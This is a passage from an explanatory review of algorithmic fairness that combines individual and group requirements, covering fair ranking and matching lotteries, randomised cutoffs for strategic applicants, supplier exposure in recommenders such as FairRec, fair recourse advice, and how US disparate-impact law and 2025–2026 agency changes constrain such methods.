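*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) lets the institution choose the individual guarantee. An institution might require that a certain candidate appear on the first page of results at least 30% of the time. This protects people from always being ranked below someone whose estimated score is only slightly higher, when the estimates are uncertain. Group limits then apply to each page of every ranking.

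Some earlier methods that draw rankings at random met the group limits only on average across many rankings. Gorantla and colleagues note that with these methods, the number of people from a group in the top k typically varies by about √k, or roughly three people on a page of ten. A recruiter looking at one list might see two women or eight when the target is five.

Their algorithm meets both requirements exactly if groups are separate or nested. It can handle women and black women, for example, but not women and black people, because those groups partly overlap. It may lower the ranking's value, which is the sum of people's scores with less weight for lower positions. For two groups that must be equally represented in every block of two positions, the expected value is at least 81% of the best possible under both requirements. This guarantee weakens for larger blocks, falling to about 45%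 for blocks of ten with the standard weights. In experiments, however, the value was at most 6% lower than that of competing methods, which did not always meet the requirements.

Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2022) offer a default lottery for institutions that don't want to set individual guarantees. In *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings*, they proved that only one lottery over rankings within the group limits satisfies the basic principles they propose, and they gave two algorithms for drawing from it.

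### Matching people to places

School admissions add another difficulty, because pupils want different schools. Panda, Louis and Nimbhorkar, in *Individual Fairness under Group Fairness Constraints in Bipartite Matching*, study the general problem of assigning "items", such as pupils, to "platforms", such as schools. Each school has a cap on how many pupils it takes from each group. Each pupil also has a guarantee of the form

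L ≤ chance of getting one of her top k choices ≤ U

where the institution sets L and U for each pupil and each k. Within these limits, the aim is to place as many pupils as possible.

If every pupil belongs to exactly one group, the algorithm finds a lottery that meets every cap and every individual guarantee, or reports that none exists. It can also handle minimum numbers for each group.

Overlapping groups make the problem much harder. Even without individual guarantees, finding the largest assignment that respects the caps is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Panda and colleagues first solve an easier version that allows fractions, so a pupil may be 30% at one school and 70% at another. They then turn the fractions into a lottery over real assignments. To stay within every cap, the algorithm scales all the fractions down, which lowers each pupil's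 chances and the number of pupils placed by about the same factor.

The proven limit on this factor is very weak. In a test with 1,000 requests by Amazon employees for access to company resources, the limit was 191, while the actual factor was at most 5.4. Across five tests on two datasets, the actual factor ranged up to 16. Even a factor of 5.4 would cut a pupil's promised 50% chance of a top choice to about 9%. Two other algorithms have proven limits that depend on how many groups compete for a platform. With five groups and large enough caps, one places at least a tenth of the best possible number. The other places at least a fifth but may exceed the caps slightly.

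These results suggest that the structure of the groups matters more than the conflict between group and individual fairness. When groups don't overlap, a lottery can achieve any feasible combination of group caps and individual chances.

### When applicants adapt to the rule

So far people's scores have been fixed, but applicants can retake a test or pay for coaching. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) considers applicants who know the cutoff and raise their scores to reach it if that is worth the cost. Suppose the cutoff is 70 and coaching is worth paying for if an applicant needs at most five more points. Someone who starts at 65 pays for coaching and gets in, while someone who starts at 64.9 doesn't try and is rejected. A fixed cutoff therefore breaks the Lipschitz condition for both the outcome and the amount people spend, since both jump at a starting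 score of 65.

Zuo and Khalili draw the cutoff at random instead. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 80, an applicant who starts at 65 gets in whenever the cutoff is 70 or lower, which is half the time. An applicant who starts at 64.9 gets in 49.5% of the time. In general, limiting the concentration of the cutoff's distribution also limits how much two people's chances can differ for each point between their scores. A similar limit applies to their expected costs. The calculation assumes that applicants learn the cutoff before they decide whether to adapt, so people who knew only the odds might behave differently.

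The method adds group fairness by giving each group its own distribution of cutoffs and limiting the gap in acceptance rates between groups. The researchers tested it on simulated people based on American credit scores and on law students who would pass or fail the bar exam. The F1 score measures how well the decisions match the true outcomes, where 1 is perfect. The individual fairness measure is the largest difference between two people's chances, divided by the distance between them.

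| Rule | F1 score | Individual unfairness | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, fixed cutoffs | 0.857 | 21.6 | 11.5 points |
| Credit, random cutoffs, 10-point limit | 0.818 | 1.0 | 11.4 points |
| Credit, random cutoffs, 4-point limit | 0.756 | 1.0 | 5.0 points |
| Law school, fixed cutoffs | 0.642 | 12.2 | 4.7 points |
| Law school, random cutoffs, 4-point limit | 0.575 | 0.7 | 2.6 points |

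Random cutoffs made treatment far smoother but moderately reduced accuracy. They did not close the gap between groups by themselves. Without a limit on the gap, the groups' acceptance rates on the credit data stayed about 36 percentage points apart, however smooth the rule was.

The individual measure is more lenient than it looks, because the distance between two people includes their race. If the data code race as 0 or 1, a black and a white applicant with the same credit score are one unit apart, and a score of 1.0 on this measure would allow one to be guaranteed a loan and the other to have no chance of one. Randomness smooths the jump at a cutoff, but it can't remove a difference between two groups' distributions of cutoffs, just as adding noise could not repair the most accurate parity correction.

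### Should better candidates have better chances?

Equal chances make sense for a citizens' assembly, where many political theorists think that every citizen has the same claim to serve. They make less sense for jobs and university places, where applicants differ in merit. In the ranking example, the fifth-best candidate by score comes first in 3 draws out of 16. Under García-Soriano and Bonchi's method, a higher scorer never has a worse expected place than a lower scorer in the same group, but an employer who hires from a single list might still miss the best person.

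Broome proposes a weighted lottery for unequal claims, in which stronger claims get better odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case that Piller discusses, in which you need a medicine to save your life and I need it to save my little finger. If a life matters 1,000 times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery gives me about one chance in 1,000. Hooker thinks it completely fair to simply give you the medicine and sees no reason to risk your life in a lottery.

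Piller accepts the verdict but not the general lesson. In his own example, two colleagues finish a task early and one of them may go home. If one did much more of the work, it would be unfair for a lottery to send the other home. If she did only slightly more, it seems wrong to give her colleague no chance. He argues that Broome's theory can explain both judgements, because neglecting a strong claim is more unfair than neglecting a weak one. When claims are very unequal, holding a lottery can therefore be less fair than satisfying the stronger claim.

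The Lipschitz condition allows a similar compromise, because an applicant's chance of admission can rise gradually with merit, from 0% for hopeless applicants to 100% for outstanding ones. A university with quotas could apply the condition within each group.

Someone still has to choose the odds in a lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) discusses the objection that nobody can measure the strength of claims well enough to weight a lottery. Broome did not want "proportion" taken too precisely, which weakens the objection, but a computer needs exact numbers. The algorithms for rankings and school places take the individual guarantees as given, just as the Lipschitz condition takes the similarity metric as given.

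### What do the losers get?

After one draw, two equally deserving people may have very different outcomes, and having had a good chance does not meet the loser's needs. Broome concedes this, since he regards even an equal lottery as only partly fair. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends lotteries on the ground that, unlike auctions, they keep unjust influences out of the choice. This argument does not always persuade the people affected. When Saunders wrote, Brighton and Hove, in England, had already caused a public outcry by allocating school places by lottery.

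Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough to justify the result to those who lose, and that it must also be true that "the result could easily have gone the other way". A public draw like the one in Michigan helps because volunteers can see which other numbers would have put them on the panel. A random number generated inside a company's software gives losers much less evidence that they could easily have won, even if the odds were identical.

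When a lottery is repeated, equal chances can lead to more equal outcomes. A job platform may rank the same people thousands of times, so each person's average position comes close to their expected position. García-Soriano and Bonchi consider their method well suited to such cases, but they also defend it for single decisions, such as university admissions, as a way to make the procedure fair.

When places are rare, independent draws are slow to even out how often people serve. If the organiser of the panel of ten held 16 assemblies with the same pool and drew a new panel each time, about 36% of A's volunteers would never serve. Using each of the 16 prepared panels once, in random order, would give everyone in A exactly one turn and everyone in B four, without changing anyone's chance of serving on any particular assembly.

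When claims are very unequal, a lottery is harder to defend the more often it is held. A hospital that held Hooker's lottery once would almost certainly save the patient's life. If it held the lottery for 1,000 such pairs, it could expect about one patient to die because the lottery saved someone else's finger instead.

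## What does hybrid fairness mean for recommendations and for advice on overturning a decision?

On a streaming service or a shopping site, the people who read the rankings have claims as well as the people and products ranked in them. Listeners want songs they will like, and artists need listeners to earn a living. A service that considers only listeners can leave most artists unheard, and one that considers only artists fills the lists with music few people want. Li and colleagues had such two-sided services in mind when they gave users and items as their example of hybrid fairness. Each side can have individual and group requirements:

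| | Individual requirement | Group requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Users | No listener would much prefer another listener's list | Older and younger listeners get equally relevant lists |
| Suppliers | Every artist appears in a minimum number of lists | Male and female artists get equal average exposure |

### A minimum for suppliers and a limit on envy

*FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) measured how unequal exposure becomes when a service recommends the 20 most relevant items to each user. It used Google reviews of 855 businesses in and around Manhattan, with 11,172 users, and records from the music site Last.fm, with 1,892 users and 17,632 artists. When relevance was a business's rating divided by its distance from the user, the less exposed half of the businesses got 32% of all recommendations. When a standard model predicted relevance from past ratings, the less exposed half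 got 5%. On Last.fm, the less exposed half of the artists got 11%.

Always recommending the least exposed items evens this out, but it ignores taste and costs some users far more than others. FairRec instead sets a minimum exposure for suppliers, which Patro and colleagues compare to a minimum wage, and tries to spread the cost fairly among users. With m users, n suppliers and k recommendations per user, the highest minimum that a service could promise every supplier is mk/n, rounded down. FairRec has two steps:

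1. Make that many copies of each item. Users take turns in a fixed order, and on each turn a user gets the most relevant item that still has copies left and is not yet on their list.
2. When the copies run out, or a user has nothing left to take, remove the limit on copies and fill the remaining places with each user's most relevant items.

Suppose three listeners get two recommendations each from four artists, P, Q, R and S, whom every listener values at 10, 8, 4 and 2. Lists based on relevance alone would all contain P and Q. Under FairRec, each artist must appear at least 6/4 times, rounded down to 1. In the first step, the first listener gets P, the second gets Q, the third gets R, and the first then gets S. In the second step, the other two listeners both get P. Every artist now appears at least once, and the three lists are worth 12, 18 and 14.

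The first listener would prefer the second listener's list. FairRec's requirement for users, envy-freeness up to one item, permits a limited amount of such envy. If V_u is the value that user u puts on a list, then for every other user w,

V_u(u's list) ≥ V_u(w's list without some one item)

Without P, the second listener's list would be worth only 8 to the first, so the requirement holds. The requirement needs no similarity metric, because it judges lists by each user's own tastes. It still ensures that two users with the same tastes get lists that differ in value by no more than the value of one item. The order of turns determines who does worse, so a service could draw that order at random to give users equal chances.

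Patro and colleagues state that FairRec always satisfies this requirement, but it can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose three listeners get four recommendations each from six artists, so each artist has two copies. Asha values A and B at 10, C and D at 9, and E and F at 0. Ben and Carla both like C and D best. After two rounds, Asha has A and B, and Ben and Carla each have C and D, so no copies of C or D remain. Ben's next choices are A and B, and Carla's are E and F. Asha already has A and B, so she has to take E and F. She values her own list at 20 and Ben's at 38, or 28 without its best artist. The proof assumes that an earlier user could have taken anything a later user takes in the same round, which is false when the earlier user already has that item.

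Every supplier is guaranteed to appear at least once, and at least n − k of them are guaranteed to reach the full minimum. In the Google data, with 20 recommendations per user, the minimum is 261 lists, and at least 835 of the 855 businesses reach it. On Last.fm, the minimum is only two lists because there are so many artists.

In the experiments, as many suppliers reached the minimum exposure under FairRec as under the supplier-first method. Users' average envy was nearly as low as when everyone got their own most relevant items, so failures like Asha's were probably rare or small. Users' recommendations were also only slightly less relevant. Compared with lists based on relevance alone, suppliers lost at most 20% of their exposure on average, and the popular suppliers were the ones that lost it. A service can choose a lower minimum, which reduces the losses to users and popular suppliers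 but leaves exposure more unequal.

Dating and job sites recommend users to one another. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) defines *double envy-freeness*, which requires that no user envy the recommendation opportunities of anyone else on their own side. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee the most matches, or vice versa.

### Adding groups on each side

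FairRec has an individual requirement on each side but no group requirement, so it is hybrid only in the broad sense. It would allow every female artist to receive exactly the minimum while male artists shared the rest. *TFROM* (2021) is closer to the narrow sense because it combines fairness between individual customers with group-level fairness among providers that each offer several items.

*Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) combines a minimum exposure for each supplier with a requirement for groups of users. The method measures how far each group's recommendation lists fall short of the most relevant lists possible, and minimises the average shortfall of the worst-served groups. With ten groups, for example, a service might focus on the worst two.

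Optimising only for the average user or the worst-off user gave disadvantaged groups lists 20–40% less relevant than those of advantaged groups. Focusing on the worst-served groups narrowed these differences without much loss to the other groups. An individual fairness requirement for users can therefore leave large gaps between groups, as it can in loan or hiring decisions.

They also found that protecting suppliers reduces users' utility more when lists are longer. Guaranteeing the highest possible minimum exposure barely reduced users' average utility with one recommendation per user, but reduced it by 15–25% with ten. A service can usually find some users for whom an obscure artist is nearly the best match, but filling ten places on every list this way is harder, especially if tastes are similar. These were simulations on film ratings, Amazon reviews and artificial data, and Seputis and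 colleagues did not test FairRec.

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that improves on FairRec for suppliers. The method leaves the trained recommender unchanged and adds a small network that raises or lowers each item's score for each user. The network is trained to move exposure towards a target both between groups of suppliers and within them, with a separate weight for each level, while keeping the lists accurate. A single measure of overall distance from the target could be small even if large imbalances remained at one level.

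The method also accounts for position. FairRec counts every place on a list equally, so a business could reach its minimum by coming last on 261 lists. Li, Cheng and colleagues give the item in position r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place and about 0.23 for twentieth. On three public datasets, their method made exposure substantially fairer than strong earlier methods, with negligible loss of accuracy. For a service concerned mainly with exposure, it is a better choice than FairRec. But its default target is an equal share for every supplier, which Patro and colleagues had rejected as too harsh on quality and competition. Its training objective also does not limit envy among users.

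Which method looks fairest also depends on the measure. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, applied the generalised entropy index, which Speicher and colleagues had used for decisions, to suppliers' exposure. They tested FairRec and seven other fairness methods, and varied the index's parameter α. A low α gives more weight to suppliers with very little exposure, and a high α gives more weight to those with a lot. The ranking of the methods reversed several times as α changed. An example with four suppliers shows how this can happen:

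| Exposure of the four suppliers | Index with α = 0 | Index with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 13, 13, 13 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 6, 6, 6, 22 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The second distribution is fairer when α is 0, and the first is fairer when α is 2. Someone who supports a minimum exposure so that no supplier starves has a reason to prefer the lower α.

### Fair decisions with unequal recourse

An institution that refuses someone can also advise them on how to get accepted. Recourse is a person's ability to turn a refusal into an acceptance by changing something about their situation. In an example from Ezzeddine and colleagues, a lender refuses someone with a credit score of 580 and an income of 30,000, but would accept them with a score of 620 and an income of 35,000. The lender would advise them to raise their score by 40 points and their income by 5,000.

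*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) shows that even perfectly accurate decisions can leave one group with advice that is much harder to follow. Suppose a bank gives a credit card to everyone with an above-average income, and this rule correctly identifies who should get one. Incomes in two groups follow bell curves with the same average, but the standard deviation is $10,000 in the first group and $20,000 in the second. Statistical parity holds because the bank approves half of each group, and equalised odds holds because it makes no errors. Yet to be approved, the average refused applicant needs about $8,000 more income in the first group and $16,000 more in the second.

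### Effectiveness, choice and a combined reward

Ezzeddine and colleagues generate a list of up to five pieces of advice, which they call actions, and measure how well the list serves refused people in each of two groups. Suppose ten people in a group were refused. One action would work for the first six, another for the fifth to the eighth, and a third only for the ninth. The measures are:

- **Individual effectiveness** is the share of people for whom at least one action works, here 90%.
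- **Group effectiveness** is the share for whom the single best action works, here 60%.
- **Choice** is the number of actions that work for at least a set share of the group. With the 60% threshold used in the experiments, this group has one choice.

Equal effectiveness requires the first two figures to be nearly the same in both groups, and equal choice requires the third to be the same. The hybrid version combines individual effectiveness with equal choice.

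A program learns to produce the list by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries changes and receives a numerical reward for the result. At each step it changes one feature in one action, such as adding 1,000 to the income in the second. The rewards are, with weights left out:

effectiveness reward = average success rate + actions in use − gap in success rates − size of the changes

choice reward = choices for group 1 + choices for group 2 − gap in choices − actions in use − size of the changes

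The hybrid reward is the sum of the two formulas. The number of actions in use raises the reward in the first formula and lowers it in the second, so these terms cancel under the equal weights used in the experiments. Both formulas penalise large changes, so the sum should favour advice that asks for small ones. As with other weighted sums, a high total does not guarantee that either requirement holds, so the experiments also set two targets. The gap in success rates had to be at most 10 percentage points, and both groups had to have the same number of choices.

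The researchers tested the method on three datasets:

- Adult has 48,842 people, with groups defined by race. Advice can change their capital gains, working hours and education.
- SSL has 398,582 criminal justice records, with groups defined by gender. Advice can change a person's age at their latest arrest and the trend in their criminal activity.
- The Alzheimer's data has 2,149 people, with groups defined by gender. Advice can change their scores on tests of memory and everyday functioning.

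People could not act on much of this advice. A person can raise their age at their latest arrest only by getting arrested again, and telling a patient to score higher on a memory test does not explain how to do so.

The table shows the share of refused people in each group for whom the advice worked, when one list served the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Individual effectiveness | Group effectiveness | Equal choice | Hybrid |
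|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 87%, 83% | 76%, 79% | 61.6%, 61.1% | 85%, 86% |
| Adult | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 97.5%, 98.5% | 99%, 100% |
| SSL | 98%, 94% | 98%, 94% | 98%, 92% | 98%, 92% |

On the Alzheimer's data, pursuing equal choice alone left almost 40% of people without advice that worked. The hybrid version avoided nearly all of that loss and had a gap of 1 percentage point between the groups, compared with 4 for the individual version. But the percentages are consistent with groups of only 86 and 72 people. If so, the individual and hybrid versions each helped 135 of the 158 people, and the gap narrowed because the hybrid version had two fewer successes in one group and two more in the other.

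### Does hybrid fairness leave the advice as good?

Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that hybrid fairness does not inherently reduce the quality of advice. Their results support this on two of the three datasets, Adult and the Alzheimer's data, where the hybrid version recommended changes about as large as the individual version did. They measure the size of a change by Gower distance, which averages the differences across features after putting each on a scale from 0 to 1.

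On SSL, the hybrid version did worse. With one list for the whole dataset, its gap in success rates was 6 points, against 4 for the individual version. In the paper's comparison of advice quality, both versions succeeded for 92.1% of one group and 91.8% of the other, but the hybrid version required much larger changes, with average distances of 0.280 and 0.264 for the two groups, against 0.093 and 0.136 for the individual version. (For the whole dataset, the paper gives a hybrid distance of about 0.22.) The hybrid advice was also less realistic, judged by how closely the changed records resembled real ones. The hybrid version brought the two groups' distances closer together, but it did so by making the advice harder for both groups to follow.

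NiCE, a method that ignores fairness, builds each person's advice from the most similar person who got the other decision. It found advice that worked for everyone on all three datasets. On Adult and the Alzheimer's data, the changes it recommended were at least twice as large as the hybrid version's. On SSL, its changes were smaller but its advice was less realistic. One drawback of a short shared list is that nothing on it works for some people.

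A larger problem is that individual effectiveness compares the share of people in each group who have some workable option, not whether similar people get similar advice. The paper's example of unfair advice involves two people with comparable finances, one told to earn 10,000 more and the other told to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. If both pieces of advice worked, the measure would count two successes, and the difference in advice would not affect the result. The experiments' version of hybrid fairness therefore combines two comparisons between groups.

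Giving everyone the same list provides some consistency, because each person gets the action that works for them with the smallest change, and similar people will often get the same one. A variant of the method sorts people into three clusters with similar features and makes a separate list for each. Success rates on the Alzheimer's data rose to between 92% and 100% for the hybrid version, but consistency is weaker because two similar people on either side of a cluster boundary may choose from different lists. The paper also counts eight options across the three clusters, compared with three for the whole dataset, as an increase in diversity, although each person still sees only two or three.

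### Comparing people with their counterparts

von Kügelgen and colleagues define fair recourse through causes. Advice that treats each feature separately can overstate what a person has to do. For example, a person who earns more will probably also save more, so a pay rise may be enough to satisfy a lender that looks at both. The cost of recourse is therefore the cost of the cheapest action that works once its effects on other features are included.

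At the group level, recourse is fair if refused people in each group need the same average effort to overturn the decision. At the individual level, it is fair if each person would have needed the same effort had they belonged to the other group and everything caused by group membership had changed too. This individual requirement extends Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual fairness from decisions to advice. Both definitions compare each person with an imagined version of themselves in the other group, so neither directly compares two similar applicants.

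Meeting the group requirement does not guarantee meeting the individual one. Suppose a bank refuses half of each group, and overturning a refusal takes the same effort on average in both. Every applicant might still have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

The individual requirement, however, can imply the group one. If each person's cost equals their counterpart's, that cost depends only on background traits that group membership does not affect. If those traits have the same distribution in both groups, as the paper's causal models assume, the average costs must also be equal, so meeting the individual requirement is enough for hybrid fairness in recourse. The researchers conclude otherwise because, in their simulations, models that met the individual requirement exactly still showed gaps of up to 0.90 in average cost. But they measured those gaps on 50 refused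 people from each group, so the gaps reflect who was in the samples.

An institution can meet the individual requirement by using only features that group membership does not influence, provided the available actions and the effort they require don't depend on the group. In the simulations, using only those features lowered accuracy from 86–91% to 58–67%. Adding the background traits behind the other features restored accuracy, but the simulations supplied the true values of those traits. A real bank would have to infer them from a causal model it cannot fully test.

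The researchers also examined 80 people from the Adult data whom a model predicted to have low incomes. The largest difference between a person's cost and their counterpart's was 61.5, for a woman aged 38 or over, from outside the United States, who worked 25 hours a week. Her lowest-cost advice was to work 92 hours, at a cost of 67. Her counterpart, an American man in the same age group, would have been told to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5. These costs are questionable because each extra weekly hour adds 1, so a professional degree has a lower cost than working six more hours a week. A different scale could change both the advice and the size of the unfairness.

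Sometimes there is a better remedy than changing the model. In the example with two income groups, the bank could equalise the cost of recourse only by approving everyone or no one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidies instead, which would move the cost from the bank to whoever pays for them. In one version, everyone in the more spread-out group who is more than $15,000 below the cutoff receives $15,000. This changes no decisions, but it reduces the gap in the average cost of recourse from about $8,000 to about $1,200.

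The subsidy also creates a new unfairness between individuals. Someone who was $16,000 below the cutoff now needs only $1,000 more, while someone in the same group who was $14,000 below gets nothing and still needs $14,000. A subsidy that shrank as income rose could close much of the gap between the groups without reversing the order of people within each group.

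## What do law and missing information allow in practice?

Most methods for hybrid fairness need data on who belongs to which group, and several give one group a different cutoff, a bonus or better odds. Discrimination law limits how institutions may use that data, and often they don't have it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others without a good enough business reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school education or a passing score on a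 general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white ones and were not significantly related to doing the job well.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact case:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
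2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

Computer scientists often match these doctrines to the two families of fairness. Wu and colleagues, for example, equate individual unfairness with disparate treatment and say that group fairness concerns disparate impact. The match is loose. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that machine learning papers usually take disparate treatment to mean that a model uses the protected attribute, whereas courts ask whether discriminatory intent motivated the decision.

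Disparate-impact law doesn't require statistical parity. In the example of the ten applicants, an employer who used the cutoff of 65 would accept 60% of A and 40% of B. B's rate is two thirds of A's, which is below the four fifths that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. But the employer should win at the second step, because the cutoff selects exactly the people who would do the job well.

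Disparate-treatment law doesn't require consistency either. An employer who rejects a strong applicant on a whim treats similar people differently, but violates Title VII only if the whim is related to a protected attribute. Decisions based on a metric that adds points for group membership, like the one in Binns's college example, can also satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair and still be unlawful. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If A and B are racial groups, a US employer can't select the top two test scorers from each. Universities have faced a similar limit on race since 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

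### When a city threw out a test

The two doctrines conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, used exams to decide which firefighters to promote. On the exam for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The city had eight vacancies, and under its rules only the ten highest scorers, all of them white, were eligible. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

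The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that throwing out the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. A gap in pass rates was not enough, because even with that gap the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally valid alternative.

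The Court said that an employer may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while it is designing a test, but that once people have taken the test, they have a legitimate expectation that the employer will use the results. For prediction models, this favours changing the model before anyone applies rather than post-processing, which changes the decisions for particular people.

### What federal agencies have changed since 2025

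The Justice Department says the 2026 opinion carries out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025 to curb disparate-impact liability. The opinion concludes that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. It interprets each step of the test in the employer's favour. Under this reading, a practice needs only to be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The worker must prove that the practice alone caused the gap, and that some alternative would reduce the gap and work equally well, taking its cost into account.

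The opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves under Title VII and state laws, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), presumably because an employer who relies on it could lose in court. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has removed references to the EEOC guidelines from its own rules, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

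In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026, removed disparate impact from the bureau's rules under that act. It is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the act, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) reports that mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act and that state laws still apply to other loans. In January, HUD (2026), the housing department, proposed deleting its own disparate-impact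 rules and leaving the interpretation of the Fair Housing Act to the courts.

The changes have the greatest effect in schools, hospitals and other bodies that receive federal money, which are covered by Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private individuals have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the agencies. The Justice Department dropped disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Education Department did so in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the health department has done the same in a final rule that KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. Where an agency has dropped the rule, patients and pupils can no longer rely on a federal disparate-impact claim under Title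 VI.

In the opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a developer who retrains a model to narrow a racial gap discriminates even if race is not an input to the model. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the test. An employer who learns of an equally good model with a smaller gap risks a disparate-impact claim by refusing it, and a disparate-treatment claim by adopting it because of the smaller gap. Courts will have to decide whether the view holds for the kind of fair test design that *Ricci* allowed.

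### Models that pursue parity without seeing the group

Many developers try to stay within the law by using the protected attribute only during training, to penalise a gap between groups. The finished model doesn't receive anyone's group as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls such methods "disparate learning processes" and shows that they can be unfair to individuals within each group.

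Their main example is a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. The employer has always hired on work experience alone. The men average 11 years and the women 5, so the employer has hired far more men. By the formula in the simulation, an applicant with 12 years of experience had a 99% chance and one with 8 years had less than 1%. The data also record hair length, which never affected hiring but is greater on average among the women. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, contrary to the text and the results.)

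Lipton and colleagues trained a model on 70% of these applicants with a standard method for equalising hiring rates, and tested it on the rest. It came close to parity, with a hiring rate about 5% higher for women than for men. But gender was not one of the model's inputs, so it raised the women's rate by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and accepted several men with much less experience because their hair was long.

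Suppose a model gives job applicants one point per year of experience plus 0.3 points per centimetre of hair, and accepts those who score at least 15. A woman with 12 years of experience and 5 cm of hair scores 13.5 and is rejected. A man with 8 years of experience and 25 cm of hair scores 15.5 and is accepted.

A consistency check may not catch this. If the similarity metric includes every recorded feature, including hair, these two people are far apart and the check permits any difference in how the model treats them. The check catches the problem only if someone has decided beforehand that the metric should count experience and ignore hair.

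The same thing happened with real applications as in the artificial hair-length example. Lipton and colleagues used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science, where men and women had almost equal admission rates, and created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and field of interest, revealed little about sex. Given a random man and a random woman, a model could tell which was which only 59% of the time. Even so, the parity method newly rejected 43 students in the test half of the data, including five women whose records resembled those of typical male applicants.

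*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) considers the long-term effects of this example. A model of this kind favours applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields with more men, such as machine learning. A woman is then worse off if she chooses machine learning, so the correction may reinforce the gender imbalance between fields that prompted it.

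Lipton and colleagues also proved that, for given acceptance rates in each group, no rule is more accurate than a separate cutoff for each group. An institution loses the least accuracy if it raises a group's acceptance rate by adding the people who only just missed the cutoff, and lowers the rate by removing those who only just passed. Both steps preserve the ranking of people within the group. A model without access to group membership has to add and remove people based on traits such as hair, so it passes over some of the best candidates.

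They tested this on five public datasets, where the groups are either men and women or married and unmarried people. Each figure is the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100% is parity. The separate cutoffs are set to match the accuracy of the group-blind method.

| Prediction task | No correction | Parity method that cannot see the group | Separate cutoffs |
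|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees who leave | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers who leave | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The group-blind method made the gap slightly worse on two datasets. On the credit card data, it also lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. These results are partly due to the approximation this method uses, but the theorem applies to all methods of this type. The theorem assumes that the institution knows each person's true probability of success, while real institutions have only estimates.

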